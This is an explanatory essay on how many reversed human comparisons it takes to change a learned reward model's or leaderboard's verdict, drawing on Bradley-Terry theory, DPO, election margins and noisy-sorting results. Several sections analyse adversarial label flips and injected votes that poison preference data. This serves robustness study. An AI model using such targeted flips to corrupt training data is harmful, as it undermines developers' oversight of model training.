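# How many flipped human comparisons it takes to change a learned reward's verdicts

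## How human comparisons become a reward's verdict

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the judgments are mistakes, others are matters of taste on which the next annotator would have chosen the other answer, and a few may come from people who want to corrupt the result. How much a reward model should be trusted depends partly on how many judgments would have to be reversed before it preferred a different answer.

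NVIDIA's page for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an open reward model from 2024, gives an example with the prompt "What is 1+1?" The network scores the answer "1+1=2" at −3.28125 and the answer "1+1=3" at −4.28125, so it prefers the right answer by 1.0. The network was trained on human labels for thousands of other pairs of answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how these labels were collected and reports that 7,118 pairs were kept, 6,766 for training and the rest for validation. How many of those labels would someone have to reverse before the network scored "1+1=3" higher? To answer that, we first need to settle several things, beginning with what a label is.

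### What annotators record

In this dataset, an annotator saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response separately, and then chose one of seven options. Six run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and skip zero, so an annotator who finds the two equally good still has to choose one. The seventh is for cases where neither response is valid. The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor "or a matter of personal preference". Their example is a pair of correct accounts of photosynthesis, where the first is preferred for its style, formatting and a few additional facts. Another reader might easily prefer the second, which is much shorter.

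A comparison, or preference label, is one annotator's judgment of which of two answers is better. A flip reverses the recorded winner without changing the answers.

The network is often not trained on the raw comparisons. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for Wang and colleagues, gave each task to three to five people. Wang and colleagues took the three marks closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They discarded tasks where the three marks lay more than two points apart (10% of the tasks) and pairs whose average rounded to zero (22%). This filtering affects how many reversed marks it takes to flip a label. If three annotators all marked −1, reversing one mark gives −1, −1 and 1, which averages to zero after rounding, so the pair is dropped from the dataset. The average still rounds to zero after a second reversal, and the label flips only after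 a third.

Other projects take a majority vote, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard practice. With three annotators, two reversals would be enough to change the majority label. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every annotator's label as a separate example, so every flip enters the training data.

People also change their own labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the scale included "about the same", so some mismatches may not be full reversals. Still, the result suggests that a recorded winner shouldn't be treated as a fixed fact about the two answers.

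### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item i a score s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

The score gap is s_i − s_j. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator prefers i to j, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Under this formula, the gap between "1+1=2" and "1+1=3" implies that about 73 in 100 annotators would prefer the correct sum, which is strangely few. This is only an illustration, because NVIDIA also trained its network by regression on the separate ratings.

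*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the common assumption that P is the share of the whole annotator population that prefers i, and that each label is a random draw from that population. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reach the same formula from slightly different assumptions. Every answer has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then chooses without randomness, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under both sets of assumptions, a label that goes against the majority need not be an error.

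Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the scores that maximize the sum, over all comparisons, of the log probability that the formula assigns to the recorded winner. With only two items, one of which won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best gap between their scores is log(73/27), or just under 1.0. With more items, setting the derivatives to zero shows that each item's actual number of wins must equal the number the formula predicts from its opponents and the fitted scores. An item that won every comparison can never meet this condition, so its score keeps rising unless the developer adds a penalty or stops the fitting early.

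The condition ties all the scores together. If A and B have both been compared with C, a change in B's results against C moves B's score, so the verdict between A and B may depend on comparisons that did not pair them. This pooling is deliberate, but it limits the preferences the model can fit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n−1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities, while the model has only n−1 free numbers to match them. For 130 items, that is 8,385 probabilities and 129 numbers. No set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

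The count is n−1 rather than n because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level, and whoever fits the scores sets it by convention. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a prompt to two language models and vote for the better reply, sets one model at 1,114 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) refits the data with the same model set at 0 and gets the same ranking.

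Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to a reward model's scores for each prompt would not change any predicted preference. This is why NVIDIA warns against comparing scores across prompts, and why a score of −3.28 for a correct sum does not indicate a problem.

### Fixed lists and reward models

The same formula has two quite different uses. One is ranking items on a leaderboard, where the list is fixed, each item has its own free score, and nobody needs a score for an item outside the list. Sun and colleagues report that, when they wrote, Chatbot Arena covered 130 language models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

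A reward model has to score answers that did not exist when the annotators made their comparisons, and it has far fewer comparisons per answer to learn from. Sun and colleagues describe the typical case as N answers and N/2 comparisons, so each answer appears in only one comparison. Fitting a separate score to each answer would be useless here, because the winner of each comparison would outscore the loser by an unlimited amount, flipping that one comparison would reverse the result, and a new answer would have no score.

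The remedy is to compute scores from features that answers share. In the simplest version, each answer has a list of measured features φ, and its score is the weighted sum w·φ. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' feature lists, and fitting it means finding the weights w. Modern reward models replace the hand-made list with a language model's internal representation of the text. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and added one linear layer that turns the representation at the end of the response into one number. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function and r is the network's score.

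This network can rank "1+1=2" against "1+1=3" even if nobody compared the two. It learns the preference from other pairs, perhaps those in which a correct answer beat an incorrect one. The labels that could reverse the preference if flipped may therefore belong to prompts unrelated to arithmetic, and there may be many of them, all supporting the same preference.

Some labels also count more than others. Wang and colleagues tried one loss that multiplies each pair's term by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Under that loss, reversing one "much better" label has the same effect as reversing three "slightly better" labels on the same pair. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, so changing a tie into a win amounts to half a flip.

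### From the reward to the trained model

Few people care about a reward model's scores for their own sake. In RLHF the language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy near the model it started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of this process in closed form:

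π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy answers prompt x with y, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Real training only approximates this, because no one can list every possible answer.

The formula implies that the trained policy can favor an answer that the reward model scores lower. Suppose the starting model gives the correct sum 20 times as often as the wrong one, and β is 1. With a score gap of +1, the trained policy's odds of giving the correct sum rise to about 54 to 1. If flipped labels turn the gap into −1, the reward model scores the wrong sum higher, but the policy still gives the correct one about seven times as often. With β at 0.1, the same reversed gap makes the policy give the wrong sum roughly 1,100 times as often as the correct one.

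DPO, short for direct preference optimization, does not train a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to write the reward as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers share a prompt, so the developer can put the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model itself to the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. The reward is now implicit in the language model, and an answer scores higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the starting model. A flipped label therefore affects the language model directly.

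### Which verdict, and which change

In the narrowest sense, a verdict is which of two answers or items has the higher fitted score. On a leaderboard, people usually care about the top item or the top-k set, which is the k highest-scoring items in any order. Huang and colleagues show that the top-k set changes exactly when some item inside it falls below some item outside it. With 130 models, checking the top place requires comparing 129 pairs, and checking the top five requires 625. For a policy, the verdict is its behaviour, such as which answer it gives most often. As the calculations above show, that behaviour can stay the same when the reward reverses, or it can amplify the reversal.

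The kind of change also matters. A flip takes a win from one side and gives it to the other, while a drop only removes the comparison, so on a single pair a drop shifts the balance half as far. An outsider can add comparisons on an open voting site, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred injected votes changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. Replacing labels at random changes only about half of them, so if coin tosses replace 10% of the labels, about 5% of all labels flip.

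The effect of flipping comparisons also depends on how they are chosen. Random flips are made regardless of a comparison's content and tend to fall on both sides of a question. A verdict may survive 300 of them in one draw and be reversed in another, so their effect is naturally expressed as a probability. Adversarial flips are chosen to do the most damage. The flip count, the smallest number of flips that reverses a given verdict after refitting, is adversarial by definition because it is a minimum over every possible choice of flips. It can be useful even without an actual adversary. Huang and colleagues, for example, studied worst-case drops to learn how much a ranking depends on a handful of votes.

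Refitting the scores without each possible subset of a large dataset would take too long, so Huang and colleagues used a fast approximation to pick out the most influential votes, then removed them and refitted the scores exactly. Because they refitted exactly, any reversal they report is real, though the search can miss others. With a neural network, two training runs on identical labels can end with slightly different scores, so a close verdict may change even when no comparison is flipped.

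To count how many comparisons it takes to change a verdict, one must first specify the verdict, the kind of change and the refitting procedure. Huang and colleagues specify all three when they report that dropping 0.003% of the votes changes the top model on Chatbot Arena. The verdict is which model ranks first, the change is dropping the worst-case set of votes, and the procedure is an exact Bradley-Terry refit. For the sum, a complete question would be how few annotators' marks someone could reverse for "1+1=3" to rank first, even after Wang and colleagues' filter is applied and the reward is retrained from the same starting network.

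## Counting flips when one pair is judged many times

Suppose a dataset contains only two answers, A and B, and N annotators have each recorded which one they prefer. A then scores higher exactly when a majority preferred it, so the vote counts determine how many flips would change the verdict.

### The margin

Let m be the margin, A's wins minus its losses. Flipping one of A's wins lowers m by 2. B overtakes A once m is below zero, which takes floor(m/2) + 1 flips, where floor means rounding down. Dropping one of A's wins lowers m by only 1, so the same reversal takes m + 1 drops.

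If A won 73 of 100 comparisons, m is 46. After 23 flips the two answers are tied at 50 each, and the 24th flip puts B ahead by 51 to 49. Those 24 flips move the score gap from about 1.0 to −0.04. Someone who could only drop comparisons would have to remove 47 of A's wins, leaving A with 26 wins to B's 27.

Election auditors use nearly the same formula. In *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015) halve the difference between two tallies and round up. They let the adversary decide ties, so the example above would take 23 changes rather than 24. Adding a vote for the loser moves the margin by 1, as dropping a vote for the winner does. In *Fragility measures for typical cases*, Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) note that Al Gore would have won the 2000 US presidential election if 538 more Floridians who had not voted had chosen him. That implies a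 margin of 537, so Gore would also have won if 269 Bush voters there had switched to him.

To change the verdict, the flips must turn wins for A into wins for B. Flipping one of B's wins raises m by 2 and makes A's lead safer. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) makes a similar point about simple elections, where auditors can ignore errors in the direction that could not have changed the winner.

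If A's share of the comparisons is p, then m = N(2p − 1), and an adversary must flip about a fraction p − 1/2 of them. In robust statistics, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to break a result is called its breakdown point. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, distinguish a breakdown measure for a whole ranking from the margin of victory, which concerns only the top item. With two items, changing the top item also reverses the ranking, so the distinction disappears.

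The score gap is a poor guide to this fraction, because the fraction grows proportionally more slowly than the gap and never exceeds one half. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% share, so flipping 5% of the comparisons removes the lead. The figure is 23% for a gap of 1, 38% for a gap of 2 and 45% for a gap of 3.

Pairs near an even split take the fewest flips to reverse. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes rankings that allow ties between similar items. For a single pair, this could mean declaring a winner only when the margin exceeds 196 in 10,000 comparisons. One flip could still turn a narrow win into a tie, but turning a declared win for A into one for B would take at least 198 flips.

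### Random flips

Now suppose that each comparison flips independently with probability e, whichever answer it favored. A's expected share becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

Random flips multiply both A's lead over an even split and the expected margin by 1 − 2e. With p = 0.73 and e = 0.1, the lead falls from 0.23 to 0.184, so A's expected share falls to 0.684. For any e below 1/2 the lead stays positive, so the expected winner doesn't change. At e = 1/2 the labels carry no information about the two answers.

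The score gap shrinks too, from 1.0 to about 0.77 in this example. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this by changing the loss. If L(A, B) is the ordinary loss for a label that prefers A to B, theirs is

[(1 − e)·L(A, B) − e·L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the unflipped label. For a single pair, minimizing it amounts to replacing the observed share q with (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which turns 0.684 back into 0.73. The correction needs a value for e, which Chowdhury and colleagues treat as known in their theory and tune by cross-validation in practice. It can't restore a verdict that flips have already reversed, because the corrected share is above one half only when the observed share is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar limit for rewards fitted on features. When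 the features are Gaussian, random flips leave the direction of the fitted weights unbiased, so robust methods can improve the scale and calibration of the fit but not its direction.

What random flips do cost is certainty. In a particular dataset they may happen to fall mostly on A's wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, limits the chance of this. If A starts with margin m, the probability that random flips remove its lead is at most

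exp(−m²(1 − 2e)² / 2N).

If A won 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, about 2,000 labels will flip, roughly four times as many as an adversary would need to erase A's lead. Yet the chance that A loses its lead is at most exp(−18), or less than 2 in 100 million, because random flips reduce A's expected margin only from 1,000 to 600, with a standard deviation of 80. If A's starting margin were 196 at the same flip rate, the expected margin would be about 118, and the chance that A loses its lead would be about 7% by a normal approximation.

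Substituting m = N(2p − 1) turns the exponent into −N(2p − 1)²(1 − 2e)²/2, and the bound then also covers a fresh sample of N noisy comparisons from a population in which a share p prefers A. N appears only multiplied by (1 − 2e)², so keeping the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. At p = 0.55, holding the bound to 1% takes 922 clean comparisons, 2,559 with a 20% flip rate and 23,026 with a 40% flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Over that range the multiplier runs from about 1.2 to 2.8, so more annotation can make up for the noise, though at real expense. The same factor appears in the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for DPO.

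### Targeted and random flips compared

A randomly chosen comparison is a win for A with probability p and a win for B with probability 1 − p, so flipping it lowers A's margin by 2(2p − 1) on average. A targeted flip, which always reverses one of A's wins, lowers the margin by 2. It therefore takes an average of 1/(2p − 1) random flips to lower the margin as much as one targeted flip, which is about two at p = 0.73, ten at p = 0.55 and fifty at p = 0.51. An adversary gains the most from choosing which comparisons to flip when the contest is close, because most random flips then cancel one another out.

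In an intermediate case, the comparisons are drawn at random but the changes to them are chosen deliberately. Alexander and colleagues define a measure of this kind as the smallest size at which more than half of all groups of that size could reverse the result if some of their members had acted differently. For the 2000 election, that size is about 30,000 registered voters drawn from the whole country, compared with 538 hand-picked Florida nonvoters. The random group must be larger because Florida nonvoters made up only 1.8% of registered voters.

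The same idea gives a much smaller difference when A has won 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons. An adversary who can reach any comparison needs 501 flips to reverse the majority. One who controls a random batch and flips only A's wins needs about 910 comparisons in that batch. If every comparison in a random batch flips, the expected lead disappears only when the batch contains 5,000 comparisons, half the dataset. An attacker who compromises a few annotators' accounts is closer to the second case than to the third.

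Errors can also be one-sided without an attacker. If annotators who prefer A misread the scale 10% of the time, perhaps because A's strengths are harder to notice, and those who prefer B never do, A's share falls from 55% to 49.5% and B wins. If both groups instead misread it 40% of the time, A would still have an expected share of 51%. An overall error rate is therefore of little use in judging a close verdict unless one also knows whether the errors favor one side.

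### Statistical significance and the flip count

A common test of whether a lead is real asks how often it would arise if annotators had no preference. Each comparison would then add 1 to the margin m or subtract 1 with equal probability, giving m a standard deviation of √N. The lead is significant at the 5% level when |m| exceeds about 1.96√N. If a lead barely passes this test, about 0.98√N flips change the winner.

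| Comparisons | Margin just significant at 5% | Winner's share | Flips to reverse it | Flips to reverse a 55% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60% | 11 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 196 | 50.98% | 99 | 501 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 50.098% | 981 | 50,001 |

The three results in the second column carry about the same statistical evidence, but the fraction of labels that has to flip falls from 11% to less than 0.1%. Statistical significance reflects how easily chance could produce the lead if every label is genuine. It does not account for labels that someone recorded wrongly or planted. With a million comparisons, a lead can therefore be statistically significant and still depend on fewer than one label in a thousand.

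If one option keeps winning 55% of comparisons, the number of flips needed to reverse its lead grows in proportion to N, while the number needed to reverse a just-significant lead grows only with the square root of N. At 100 comparisons, the 55% share isn't significant, and six flips reverse it. More data protects a verdict against a fixed fraction of bad labels only if the annotators' preference is lopsided enough.

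Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, works through this two-option case and then proves a general theorem that covers nearly all common voting rules. As the number of random votes, N, grows, the number of changes needed to reach a given outcome is almost always zero, of order √N, of order N, or infinite, meaning that no number of changes would produce that outcome. The theorem does not establish how large N must be before this pattern holds. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, shows that when voters are evenly divided, the chance that B changed votes could alter the winner grows in proportion to B/√N until it levels off. For one evenly split pair with 10,000 comparisons, flipping 10 comparisons from the leading option to the other would be enough to change the winner about 15% of the time, and flipping 50 would be enough about 68% of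 the time.

Medical researchers use a related count, the fragility index, which is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to lose statistical significance. *The fragility index*, a review of 123 trials in head and neck cancer, found a median of 2. In 71 of the trials, the index was no larger than the number of patients the researchers had lost track of, so the missing outcomes alone could have made the result nonsignificant.

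It takes fewer flips to remove statistical significance than to reverse the winner. In the table's middle row, one flip takes the 196-vote lead below the significance threshold, while reversing the lead takes 99. With a 55% share of 10,000 votes, significance disappears after 403 flips and the winner changes after 501.

Condon, Sexton and colleagues (2020), in *The weakness of fragility index exposed*, object that the index puts too much weight on the significance threshold and is hard to compare between trials of different sizes. They simulated trials large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. The median index was only 10, and the highest was 55, in a trial of 34,078 patients, so a well-designed trial would normally have a low index. The first objection doesn't apply to the flip count, because it uses no threshold. The second does apply, and a flip count means little without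 N, since 99 flips are nearly 1% of 10,000 comparisons but only about 0.01% of a million.

Even then, the margin between two items gives the exact count only if nothing else affects the result. Blom and colleagues describe the 2011 election for the Australian seat of Balmain, which used instant-runoff voting. This system repeatedly eliminates the last-placed candidate and passes that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice. The Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the final round, so changing 1,239 ballots would have reversed that result. But the Greens had finished just 775 votes ahead of Labor in the previous round. Changing 388 ballots there, less than a third as many, would have eliminated the Greens and changed the winner.

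## Random label errors across many items

Preference datasets usually contain only one or a few judgments of each of many thousands of pairs, so any protection against random flips has to come from combining comparisons across pairs. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless values. The models still improved as the dataset grew, which suggests that this protection can be substantial.

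Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split each set into 300 pairs. In the noiseless version of the dataset, the response with the higher score won. In the noisy version, they drew each winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability for that score gap. They then trained much smaller reward models on each version, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and scored the picks with the large model.

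With both noiseless and noisy labels, the best gain over an average response grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve accounts for 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. These percentages measure only how well the curve's shape fits, so the noise may still have lowered the reward somewhat. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more data before the errors average out.

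How can a dataset with a third of its labels reversed still be useful? Much of the answer comes from older work on ranking.

### Sorting with unreliable comparisons

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, consider n items with a true order and one comparison for each pair. Each comparison is correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. They choose the order that agrees with the most comparisons and prove that, with high probability, no item is more than a constant times log n places from its true position and the displacements add up to at most a constant times n.

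The exact order can't be recovered, because two neighbors in the true order are compared with each other only once, and that comparison may be wrong. In the simplest version of the model, the other comparisons can't help, because both neighbors have the same chance of beating any third item.

Large mistakes are unlikely because they require many labels to be wrong at once. An order that reverses d pairs can match or beat the true one only if at least half of those d comparisons are wrong. The chance of that is at most exp(−2dγ²), where γ is 0.5 minus the error rate. With a 20% error rate, γ is 0.3, so an order with 50 reversed pairs has at most about a 1 in 8,000 chance. Braverman and Mossel then show that there are few enough badly wrong orders that probably none of them will match or beat the true one.

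Their method needs on the order of n log n comparisons, with a constant that depends on γ. It could not need many fewer, because n items have n! possible orders and one error-free comparison can at best halve the number of candidates. Ordering 130 items therefore takes at least 731 comparisons, even without errors. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a label with a 20% chance of error carries 0.28 bits of information, which raises the minimum to about 2,600. At a 40% error rate, a label carries 0.03 bits and the minimum is about 25,000.

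If annotators can judge the same pair repeatedly, with independent errors each time, their answers are enough to recover the exact order of n items. The simplest way is to run an ordinary sorting algorithm and repeat each comparison about log n times. More refined methods reduce the total to the order of n log n comparisons.

These sorting methods use earlier answers to choose each new pair, but developers often fix the pairs in advance. For N comparisons of pairs drawn at random from n items, *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives an algorithm that puts every item within about n²/N places of its true rank, times logarithmic factors. Reducing that error to a few places requires N to approach n², which is about as many comparisons as there are pairs.

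### Scores from random pairs

A constant error rate is pessimistic in one respect, because people confuse two similar answers more often than a good one and a terrible one. The Bradley-Terry model includes this effect. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) uses the model to estimate scores with a random walk. The walk moves from each item to one of its opponents, with a higher probability for opponents that beat it more often. The share of time the walk spends at an item estimates its strength, which is the exponential of its Bradley-Terry score. Wins over strong opponents therefore count for more than wins over weak ones.

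Suppose each item meets about d randomly chosen opponents, each chosen pair is compared k times, and the strongest item is b times as strong as the weakest. Negahban and colleagues prove that the relative error in the strengths is at most

8C·b^(5/2)·√(log n / (kd))

with probability at least 1 − 10n^(−C/8), provided that d ≥ 10C² log n and kd ≥ 128C²b⁵ log n. The useful part is the square root. Each item takes part in about kd comparisons, and four times as many halve the error bound. The constants are far too loose to plan a dataset with. For 130 items, C must exceed 3.8 before the probability is above zero, and each item would then need about 700 opponents when only 129 exist. In simulations with 400 items, the method's error was about the same as that of maximum likelihood and fell as 1/√k.

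Random pairing itself requires a minimum number of comparisons, because an item that has never been compared with another can't be ranked. With 130 items and 316 randomly drawn pairs, an average of one item still has no comparison. The number of random pairs needed to link all n items grows as n log n. Fang and colleagues report that later proofs show maximum likelihood can score every item accurately with a number of pairs of this same order. If the pairs are not random and connect the items poorly, many more can be needed.

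### The gap at the decision boundary

Often only the top k items matter. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study the plainest method, which counts each item's wins and keeps the k items with the most. They define an item's win rate as its chance of beating an item drawn at random from the list. Let Δ be the difference in win rate between the kth and (k+1)th items, and let m be the average number of comparisons per item. Up to a negligible difference in how m is counted, they prove two statements:

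- If Δ ≥ 8√(log n / m), counting wins finds the correct top k except with probability at most n^(−14).
- If Δ ≤ (1/7)√(log n / m), every possible method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of error in some cases.

The number of comparisons must therefore grow as 1/Δ². *Spectral MLE* (Chen and Suh, 2015) proves the same growth under the Bradley-Terry model, with Δ measured in strengths. The difficulty depends on the items on either side of the cutoff because they are the easiest to confuse. An item's observed win rate fluctuates by about 1/(2√m), and the top-k set changes if the fluctuations of these two items exceed the gap between them. Errors in the order within the top k, or far below it, do not change this set.

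Suppose the 10th of 100 items wins 70% of its comparisons and the 11th wins 65%. The first statement guarantees the correct top 10 with about 5.8 million comparisons, and the second rules out a general guarantee with fewer than about 1,900. The table below uses a normal approximation to give a more practical figure, the number of comparisons needed for a 99% chance that the 10th item finishes ahead of the 11th if both face randomly drawn opponents. The last two rows use the earlier result that random flips shrink every lead by the factor 1 − 2e.

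| Flip rate | Win rates of 10th and 11th items | Comparisons per item | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% and 65% | 950 | 47,000 |
| None | 70% and 67.5% | 3,700 | 186,000 |
| 20% | 62% and 59% | 2,900 | 144,000 |
| 40% | 54% and 53% | 26,900 | 1.3 million |

Halving the gap between two win rates increases the number of comparisons needed more than flipping a fifth of the labels does. By the same approximation, about 26,000 comparisons per item, the Chatbot Arena average, can distinguish two models whose win rates are near 50% and differ by one percentage point.

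Ordering all 100 items is much harder than finding the top 10. Their win rates all lie between 0 and 1, so the smallest of the 99 gaps is at most about 0.01, a fifth of the boundary gap in the example. Resolving a gap that small takes about 25 times as many comparisons. Ordering is harder still under the constant-error model, where neighbors' win rates differ by only 2γ/n. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) notes that with one comparison per pair, the chance that the truly best item has the most wins falls roughly as 1/√n, so a long list can be nearly in order and still have the wrong item on top.

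### Voters who answer in reverse

In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) assume that a fraction η of voters answer faithfully and the rest answer in reverse. If a faithful voter would choose A over B with probability 0.8, a reversed voter chooses A with probability 0.2. Each comparison comes from a randomly drawn voter, so it is equivalent to a faithful answer flipped with probability 1 − η.

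If the developer knows η, the number of comparisons needed to find the top K is of the order

n log n / ((2η − 1)²Δ²).

Suh and colleagues prove that no method can reduce this requirement by more than a constant factor. The requirement is about 1.6 times as large with 10% reversed voters as with none, 4 times as large at 25%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%. Above 50%, the fitted ranking comes out in reverse order unless the developer knows to flip it.

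Voters who answer by tossing a coin do much less harm, because half of their answers are right by chance. The requirement then rises by a factor of 1/η², where η is the share of voters who don't toss coins. If 40% of voters toss coins, the requirement rises less than threefold, compared with 25-fold when the same share answers in reverse.

When η is unknown, Suh and colleagues first estimate it from the data, and their upper bound grows to n log² n / ((2η − 1)⁴Δ⁴). They leave open whether such a large increase is necessary. It may not always be necessary if items are ranked by counting wins, because reversed voters pull every win rate toward 50% by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. Shah and Wainwright's guarantee for counting wins holds for any win probabilities, so it applies to the shrunken rates without an estimate of η. But it assumes that repeated comparisons keep drawing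 new random opponents, whereas Suh and colleagues repeat comparisons on a fixed set of pairs.

Malicious voters could choose which comparisons to corrupt, unlike the reversed voters in this model. However, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) show in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* that maximum likelihood stays accurate when a small number of comparisons are arbitrarily wrong.

### Rewards fitted on shared features

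A reward fitted on features learns a weight for each feature instead of a score for each answer, so the number of features replaces the number of items in the error bound. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) gave the first such bounds for human preference data. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, the maximum-likelihood error in score gaps, measured over pairs like those in the training data, shrinks as √(d/M).

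Under standard logistic-regression theory, the typical error in the score gap is about 2√(d/M) for pairs that divide annotators almost evenly, where d is the number of features and M is the number of comparisons. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the error is about 0.2. If each label also flips with probability e and the developer corrects for it, the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), to 0.33 at a 20% flip rate and 1.0 at 40%. The same factor appears in the DPO bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, because correcting for flips also amplifies the remaining randomness.

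A small average error does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also show that a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers uncertain scores, succeeds if the data cover the right kinds of answer.

Random flips make this worse. Suppose 80% of annotators dislike each of 100 rare features, and each feature separates the two answers in only five comparisons. By chance, a majority of the five labels will favor the feature in about 6 of the 100 cases. If 20% of labels are also flipped at random, the expected number rises to 19. The reward is still right about most of the features, but policy training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy may adopt the 19 that the reward has wrong.

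For neural networks the guarantees are far weaker. Sun and colleagues bound the error of a network that scores answers from embeddings, lists of d numbers that represent the text. Ignoring logarithms, their bound shrinks as M to the power −(1 + α)s/((1 + α)s + d), where s measures the smoothness of the true reward and α measures how rarely annotators are nearly unanimous. With s = 2, α = 1 and d = 100, halving the bound takes 67 million times as much data. Networks learn faster than this in practice, presumably because real preferences are simpler than the worst case the bound covers. For now, experiments are a better guide to how much label noise a neural reward can tolerate.

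### Experiments with flipped labels

Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels at six noise levels, from 5% to 38% wrong labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers and scored the pick with the model that had supplied the labels. They compared models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to simpler classifiers, which look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the answers picked by both kinds of model scored lower, but the classifiers' scores fell less.

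Chowdhury and colleagues tested how noise affects DPO, using movie-review sentiment and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Their corrected loss was more robust to flipped labels than ordinary DPO was.

These results are less reassuring than the scaling study, in which the trend survived 33.6% wrong labels. They differ partly because the studies measure different things. Suppose the gain in reward were exactly proportional to √(log M). If 33.6% of labels flipped regardless of content, the factor (1 − 2e)² means that 300,000 labels would provide only as much information as about 32,000 clean ones. But √(log M) would fall only from 3.55 to 3.22, reducing the gain by 9%. Recovering that 9% would take about nine times as many labels.

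The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. Both Sun and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues made errors more likely on close pairs, so most of the wrong labels concern pairs where the worse answer is only slightly worse. The Bradley-Terry loss assumes exactly this pattern of errors. Flips made regardless of content, at the same overall rate, would also reverse a third of the obvious cases, so I don't expect the 33.6% result to carry over to careless annotators.

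This also makes the raw error rate a poor measure of data quality. Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators may label only 67.5% of pairs correctly when answers to a prompt vary little in quality, and 84.3% when the variance is ten times as large. Comparing answers to different prompts widens the gaps in quality, and in their experiments it produced better reward models, especially where answers to the same prompt were similar. But very wide gaps are also a problem in their theory, because when nearly all annotators agree, a small error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the score.

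### Errors concentrated on one kind of answer

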